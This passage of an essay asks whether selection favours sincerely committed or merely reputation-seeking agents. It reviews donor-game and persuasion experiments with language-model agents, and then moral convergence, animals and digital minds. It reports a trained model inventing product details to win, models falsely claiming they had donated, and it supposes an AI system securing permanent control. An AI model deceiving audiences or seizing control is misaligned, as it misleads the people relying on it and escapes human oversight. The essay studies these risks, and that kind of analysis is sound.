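The simulated audience saw only the messages and could not check them against the facts, so an invented detail could win as easily as a true one. Selection acted on what the audience could see, as premise 2 would predict. But the models had no reputation to protect, because no customer received a product or warned anyone else about it.

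It is also unclear how much the dishonesty helped. After training, Qwen's sales pitches misrepresented products more but won hardly any more often. The model may have learned to write more specific and enthusiastic pitches, and made up details when it had none. Models that also learned to predict the audience's comments, which is close to the skill a Machiavellian agent needs, won slightly more contests on average than models trained on the winning messages alone, but the effect on honesty was not clearly different.

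### Reputation among language-model agents

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had groups of 12 language model agents play a donor game for 12 rounds. Donors chose how much to give, and the receiver got twice that amount. Before deciding, donors saw what the receiver had given in the previous round and some of what that receiver's earlier partners had given, so agents had a reputation to protect. The six richest agents then survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

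Over ten generations, agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative in three runs out of five, while those based on GPT-4o became less cooperative. In those three runs, the first generation of Claude agents gave away at least 50% on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. The outcome may therefore have depended on how generous the first agents happened to be. Both models are now several releases old. Later donors could see what each agent had given, so the experiment could not show whether agents valued generosity for its own sake or gave to look generous.

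Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, compared games in which agents could earn a reputation with games in which they could not. They used eight models and told the agents to maximise their own long-term gains in a donor game where no two agents met twice. In some games, receivers could gossip by sending everyone a message about how the donor had behaved. Four of the models were *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Agents based on these four never gave anything without gossip, but with it they gave between 69% and 100% of the time, depending on the model.

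When the agents knew how many rounds there would be, the reasoning models mostly refused to give, even when they could gossip. Game theory predicts this. Agents have no reason to protect their reputations in the last round, so they have nothing to lose by refusing in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round.

The other four were ordinary chat models, and some of them gave when they had nothing to gain. GPT-4o Mini gave 36% of the time when there was no gossip. Zhu and colleagues call such generosity irrational, since the agents had instructions to serve themselves. Such a model might care about helping, or it might have misunderstood the game. The reasoning models evidently understand when a reputation is worth having. They behaved like Machiavellian agents, but the researchers had told them to be self-interested, so the experiment doesn't show how they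 would behave without those instructions.

False gossip did less damage in this study than in Számadó and colleagues' simulations. Zhu and colleagues introduced two agents that never gave, praised each other and slandered everyone else. With most models, the honest agents checked the gossip against their own experience and so still ended up better off than the slanderers. In another version, donors could lie about what they had done. The stronger reasoning models remained mostly generous and honest. Some weaker models refused to give but claimed they had, which reduced their earnings in the long run.

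Some reasoning models cooperate even when their reputation is not at stake. *SODE* (2026) reports that reasoning models cooperated about 12 percentage points more often when their actions went on a public record, compared with 4 points for models tuned only to follow instructions. But the reasoning models cooperated 60% of the time even without any information about reputation, compared with 20% for the others. Zhu and colleagues' reasoning models gave nothing without gossip, so a model's private behavior probably depends a good deal on its instructions and on the game.

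Reputation may also be a weak incentive among AI agents. *CoopEval* (2026) found that reputation sustained cooperation much less well than repeated dealings with the same partner did. More information about a partner's past slightly reduced cooperation, and agents cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history. If AI agents don't reliably reward good conduct, premise 1 is weaker among them than among people, and neither committed agents nor skilled pretenders gain much from a good reputation.

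None of these experiments tested the whole argument. To do that, researchers would have to let agents act both in public and in private, copy the agents that did best, and see how the copies behaved in private.

### Whether future people will want what is right

Selection would matter less if future people, with abundant resources and excellent advice, came to agree about what is right and wanted to do it. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that this is unlikely, even in reasonably good conditions.

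They also argue that people agree about morality today partly because those who express unusual views risk disapproval and find it harder to cooperate and trade with others. For example, most countries that are not democracies now pretend to be. If agents need each other less in future, this pressure to conform may weaken. But Machiavellian conformity in one generation may also produce real conviction in a later one. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

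The rest of the argument concerns motivation and would apply even to people who didn't care what anyone thought of them. If sincere moral judgement always motivates, as some philosophers hold, people may avoid learning moral truths they don't want to act on. If it doesn't, they may learn the truth and ignore it. AI advisers may come to reason about ethics better than any human, but people can choose advisers who share their existing views, as politicians do now.

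People wealthy enough to satisfy their own needs may spend what is left on others, but MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that some selfish wishes have no natural limit, such as the wish to own more galaxies than a rival. They estimate that billionaires now give away about $50 billion a year, or around 6% of the income their wealth could produce. Patience could also favour altruists who save for future generations, but selfish people and fanatics can be patient too.

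MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about trade. Even if only a small minority want to do what is right, they may be able to get much of what they value by trading with people who care about different things. For example, most people might be content with a pleasant civilisation in the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority. Such a bargain requires both sides to keep their word after they have what they wanted, which will depend on commitment unless somebody can enforce it.

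### What good conduct before an audience leaves out

A world of Machiavellian agents could still be a tolerable place to live. Shops would give correct change and builders would put up sound houses if people could see what they did and take their business elsewhere. The losses would fall on people who have no audience to protect them.

Some of those affected cannot influence anyone's reputation themselves. According to Forethought, people slaughter some 200 million chickens a day, and chickens can't organise, strike or speak up for themselves, as oppressed groups of people have done. Developers might design digital minds never to complain. People can object on behalf of such beings, and a company may then treat them better to protect its reputation, but only as far as the public cares about them and can see what happens to them. When it is unclear whether a digital mind can suffer, its owner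 has plenty of room to treat it badly without seeming immoral, and a reason not to find out.

Some choices leave nobody able to respond afterwards. Glaucon's shepherd needed his ring to kill the king, but needed it much less once he was king himself. A government that can abolish elections for good, or an AI system that can secure permanent control, has little to fear from a bad reputation afterwards. The reasoning models in the donor game stopped giving for a similar reason when the game had a known end. These choices may matter most to everyone else, and an agent's good record gives little assurance about how it will make them.

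The audience may also be wrong. In a society that approves of slavery, an agent that wants a good reputation will help return people who escape. A committed agent that understands the society equally well may see that the society is mistaken and hide them, even though it gains nothing by doing so and would lose its reputation if discovered. Machiavellian agents have no reason to do good in secret or to support an unpopular reform before it starts to win.

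Commitment can also be dangerous, because an agent can keep acting on a wrong principle after everyone else has seen the mistake. Hendrycks worries that powerful AI systems could preserve the moral errors of the time that produced them, as systems built in the 1960s might have preserved that decade's prejudices. An agent that cared only about its reputation would change its conduct when public opinion changed. But someone else would have to notice the error first and put up with being disliked for pointing it out.
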